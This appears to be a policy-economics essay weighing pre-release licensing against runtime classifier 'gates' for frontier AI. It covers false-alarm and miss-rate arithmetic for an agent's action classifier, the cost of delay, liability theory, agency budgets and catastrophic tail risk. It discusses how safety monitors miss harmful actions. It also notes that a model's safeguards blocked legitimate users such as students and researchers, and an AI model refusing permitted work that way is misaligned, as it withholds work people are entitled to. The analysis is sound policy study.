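C_G = N × [c + (1 − p) × f × k + p × m × H]

Here c is the cost of checking one output, p is the share of outputs that are harmful before the gate acts, f is the false alarm rate, k is the cost of one false alarm, and m is the miss rate.

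Every part of the gating bill grows with use. In the licensing bill, only the harm that gets through does, although a day's delay also costs more if many people are waiting for the model. A $10 million review works out at one cent per output for a model that produces a billion outputs, and at $10 per output for one that produces a million. A gate that costs a tenth of a cent per check costs the same per output in both cases. (Building the gate costs something too, but a company can use it for several models or rent one.)

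With both checks in place, the harm that gets through is N × p_L × m × H. Halving the share of harmful outputs (p_L) therefore reduces harm as much as halving the gate's miss rate (m). But as licensing makes harmful outputs rarer, a larger share of the gate's alarms will be false.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The gate wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions and misses 17 per cent of the harmful ones, the error rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier. A person spends two minutes on each flagged action. The second column shows the same gate when only 10 of the actions are harmful.

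| | 100 harmful actions | 10 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 83 | About 8 |
| Harmful actions missed | 17 | About 2 |
| False alarms | About 4,000 | About 4,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2% | 0.2% |
| Review time | 136 hours | 134 hours |
| Review time per harmful action caught | 1.6 hours | 16 hours |

These rates are only illustrative, because the 17 per cent figure is based on few cases and nobody knows how often agents in general take harmful actions. In Claude Code, people never see most alarms, because the agent can first try a different approach.

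The share of alarms that are real is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

When harm is rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the miss rate. For half the alarms in the first column to be real, the gate would have to wrongly stop no more than about one in 12,000 harmless actions.

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each alarm costs $2 to review. Catching a harmful action then costs about $100 in the first column and nearly $1,000 in the second, so the gate is worth running only if the average harmful action would cost more than that.

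A stricter gate can cost much more for each additional harmful action it catches. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier, used alone, missed only 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. In the first example, it would catch about ten more harmful actions and need 2,700 more hours of review, or roughly $15,600 for each. Spending that much would be well worth it if the agent might help someone make a pathogen, but not if it might only delete a few files.

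### What waiting costs

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would not by itself keep a new model from customers. But a review before release could easily take as long, and its cost depends on what people can use in the meantime:

loss = T × (V_new − V_old)

The V in the licensing formula is the difference between V_new, the daily value the new model would have, and V_old, the daily value of the best model already available.

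If a new model would be worth $10 million a day to its users and developer, and they already get $8 million a day from an older one, a 60-day wait would cost them $120 million and a 90-day wait $180 million. If no other model could do the work, they would lose $600 million to $900 million. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was closer to the first case, because customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

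If a developer replaces its model every year, a wait of 60 to 90 days takes up 16 to 25 per cent of the model's time as the newest. With a six-month cycle, it takes up 33 to 49 per cent. The yearly loss stays the same, though, if the developer releases twice as often but improves each model half as much, because it has twice as many waits and each loses half as much. The loss rises if progress itself speeds up, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

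These calculations assume that work on the next model continues during the review. A wait of the kind Amodei wants could also slow that work, as it is intended to. If it added 75 days to a six-month cycle, a developer would finish about four models instead of six in three years.

Anthropic has set itself a much shorter wait of 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the difference is a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So a developer can make up for part of what it loses in a delay if it uses the time to make the model or the company safer.

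Gating can also delay a release. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at catching misuse, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Delay also affects competition between countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A single 90-day wait that China didn't match would use up a quarter to half of that lead, and repeated waits could use up all of it.

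### Approving the bad and delaying the good

An approval system can let a dangerous product through or hold back a useful one, and drug regulation has done both. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. An FDA reviewer kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence.

Critics of the FDA point to its slow approval of beta blockers, now a common treatment for high blood pressure. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the agency approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that delays in approving these drugs led to thousands of deaths a year. These estimates depend on how many patients are assumed to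 have taken the drugs had they been available. The drugs also turned out to work, which a regulator in 1965 could not have known. Still, if a drug saves lives, some people must die when it is delayed by several years.

The essay also explains why regulators might prefer to delay. People blame officials when an approved drug causes harm, but rarely for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. An AI regulator would probably face some of the same pressure, since the victims of a bad model would be easier to identify than the people a delayed one would have helped. It would also face pressure not to delay. When Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", the White House chief of staff responded by praising the president's support for innovation.

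The essay's comparison of timescales is less convincing. It sets the 10 to 15 years a drug takes to develop against the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last, but the drug figure counts from discovery and includes laboratory work and clinical trials. The FDA's targets for reviewing medical devices, 90 to 320 days, are a closer match for the delay a licence would add, though 320 days would still be most of a model's useful life.

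A regulator can reduce the harm from delay without reviewing faster. Sexton would give the defenders of critical infrastructure access first, and would make decisions to block a model as temporary and reversible as possible. Some of the people who would benefit most would then hardly wait. Giving one group access first works for a model on the developer's servers, but not for open weights, because the first users could copy them.

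### When is it worth checking in advance?

Economists have long studied a related choice between regulating a dangerous activity in advance and making people pay for the harm afterwards. Donald Wittman pointed out in 1977 that making people pay afterwards becomes less attractive when detecting injuries and working out who caused them costs more than monitoring precautions.

Some harms from AI are easier to trace than others. If an AI agent orders a weekly drug to be taken daily, there is a patient, a prescription and probably a log, so the injury is fairly easy to trace. If a chatbot helps someone with one step towards a biological weapon, investigators may never connect the attack to the conversation. It is easier to check whether the developer tested the model and installed a classifier.

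*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) argues that four factors should decide between liability and regulation: whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, these factors don't all favour the same system. A developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator does, which favours liability. Lawsuits also cost little until someone gets hurt, while a licensing agency has to review safe models along with dangerous ones.

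Developers' limited ability to pay is a strong reason to favour regulation over liability when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $10 million. The threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. It has reason to spend even less if there is a good chance that nobody would trace the damage to it.

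*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows why combining liability with regulation generally works better than relying on either alone. A regulator lacks perfect information, so it will demand too much care from some companies and too little from others. Liability can give companies a reason to take more care where a rule is too weak, and the rule sets a minimum for companies that don't fear a lawsuit.

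Gates don't fit fully into this theory. A hospital might install one to avoid lawsuits or to comply with a regulation. Either way, the gate checks for a harmful action just before it would happen, after a check on precautions and before a claim for damages. It is most useful where harmful actions are easy to recognise at that moment.

### Who pays?

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has about $15 million for the 2026 budget year. This figure, from the think tank IFP, combines as much as $10 million from Congress with part of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so the whole budget would pay for about 43 of them, leaving nothing for computing power.

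Almost everyone who has studied the budget wants to increase it, but they disagree about by how much. In June a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment proposing $100 million. He then withdrew it because, he said, it wasn't yet possible to know the right amount. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing facilities.

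| Proposal for CAISI | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| House bill, June 2026 | $20 million |
| IFP, limited version | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP, full version | $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |
| Sexton | At least $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year on AI testing to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. IFP's own figure of $84 million would cover testing, standards and monitoring. A licensing agency would also need people to write requirements, inspect companies and defend license refusals in court. All the annual figures in the table are still small compared with the cost of training frontier models, which is hundreds of millions of dollars per model.

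Saving money by giving the agency too few review teams can be expensive for everyone else. If developers submit 12 models a year and each takes one team 60 days, a single team can finish only six, and the queue grows by six every year. A second team would roughly keep up. In the earlier example, where each day of delay loses $2 million, the second team would very quickly save more than it costs.

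Developers would pay for their own tests and paperwork, and could also pay fees to the agency. If the agency charged what the FDA charges for its strictest device review, about $579,000, it would raise only about $7 million from 12 models, so it would need much higher fees or public money.

With gating, the developer or the customer pays for the computing, which adds only about 1 per cent to costs for Anthropic's weapons classifier. Much of the remaining burden falls on users, through false alarms. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. A company can easily underestimate this burden because no one's accounts record the biology students and security researchers who are blocked.

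### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

A fixed cost is hardest on developers with the least money or the fewest users. A $5 million review adds 2.5 per cent to the cost of a model that took $200 million to train, but doubles the cost of one that took $5 million. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that large companies can afford lawyers and survive a delay, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't. Developers who give their weights away may also have no income from the model's use to cover the cost.

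The same writers had earlier warned that established companies would help shape the rules and benefit from raising their rivals' costs. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* describes a friendly Senate hearing in May 2023 at which witnesses, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at least partly embraced ideas that included licensing. That is a reason for suspicion, although a company can benefit from a rule it supports and still be right about the danger.

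Supporters of licensing reply that thresholds would exempt nearly everyone except the largest developers. *Certified Safe* would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Parekh notes that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Any company that can fund such a training run can probably afford the review.

A threshold addresses most of the worry about start-ups and universities, but it favours the leading developers. A challenger reaches the threshold just as it becomes a serious rival to them, and they already have compliance departments and a history with the regulator. Lowering the threshold to catch small but capable models would bring back the burden on small developers. Small firms that build products on a licensed model would not need their own licence, but they would have to wait for the model to get one.

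Rules set in advance can also help newcomers. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that when courts make mistakes, the risk of unpredictable lawsuits discourages firms from entering a market. A safety standard can reduce that risk, especially if complying with it protects the firm from being sued. Without that protection, one large verdict could bankrupt a start-up. But the argument depends on the standard separating safe products from unsafe ones reasonably well, and such a standard is hard to write for a frontier model.

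Gating should distort competition less than licensing, because its cost rises with use and a small company can rent a gate. Large developers still have an advantage, since they see more attacks and have more data for training their classifiers.

### Harm too large to bear even once

Both cost formulas multiply the number of harmful outputs by the average harm. This makes sense for wrong prescriptions or deleted files, where the people responsible can compensate the victims and correct the fault. It works poorly when a single failure could kill millions.

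Suppose each new model brings benefits worth $1 trillion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $50 trillion. The expected loss is $0.5 trillion, so on average each release looks worthwhile. But after 50 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

or about 39 per cent. If society couldn't recover, the benefits of later models would never arrive to make up for the loss. A regulator that takes this seriously would first set a ceiling on the total chance of catastrophe, and only then look for the cheapest way to stay below it.

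For a widely used model, that ceiling makes extreme demands on a gate. Let q be the chance that any one output causes a catastrophe after getting past every check. Over N independent outputs, the chance of at least one is

Q = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If each output has a one in a billion chance of failure (q), the chance of at least one failure in a billion outputs (Q) is about 63 per cent. To keep Q below 1 per cent, q has to be under about one in 100 billion. Confirming that directly with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 billion trials without a failure, which is more than any test could run. Attackers make matters worse because they repeat whatever works, so the outputs are no longer independent.

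A licensing regulator can't measure such small probabilities either, but it can refuse a model that has a dangerous ability at all, which removes the need for a nearly perfect gate on that model. Refusing the model also means losing all its harmless uses, and possibly some safety. If refusing or delaying a careful developer's model lets a careless developer get ahead, that adds its own chance of catastrophe, which the regulator has to count under the same ceiling.
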